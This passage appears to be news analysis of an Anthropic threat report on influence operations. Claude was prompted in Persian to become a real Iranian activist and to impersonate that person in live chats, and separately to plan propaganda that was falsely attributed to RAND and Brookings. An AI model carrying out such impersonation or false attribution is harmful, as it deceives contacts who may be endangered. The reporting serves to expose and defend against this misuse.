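Anthropic's September report describes a use of AI that would have been harder to replace. Someone gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real Iranian activist, had it copy the activist's writing style and told it in Persian that it was now that person. Claude then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware that the account was AI-assisted.

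Hoskins had no old friends who knew how he wrote, so any competent prose would do, but the activist's contacts could have noticed a wrong joke or an unfamiliar turn of phrase. A human impostor would have needed nearly 47 hours just to read all the posts at 20 seconds each, and would then have had to keep up the imitation in one conversation after another.

Anthropic linked the people behind this impersonation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government. At least four of them worked for official media outlets of the group's political wing.

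Anthropic also found government-aligned users falsifying the source of political material. The users of three accounts worked in or for Iranian propaganda institutions. They used Claude to plan campaigns and make official messages look like the work of foreign writers or independent news sources. During the 2026 war, they attributed false claims to real Western research institutions, including RAND and Brookings. Anthropic rated this activity Category Three. It could name the propaganda institutions partly because the users kept mentioning their employers and roles to Claude. OpenAI does not appear to have had this kind of evidence for Bogus Bylines.

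The MEK-linked operation scored only two on the Breakout Scale, the same as the Bogus Bylines comments, because its material stayed on the group's own media and accounts. The scale measures how far material spreads, so private conversations barely affect the score. But the operators sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 of the false activist's contacts at once, and used about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Someone in Iran who confided in the false activist could be in much more danger than a reader of Hoskins's columns.
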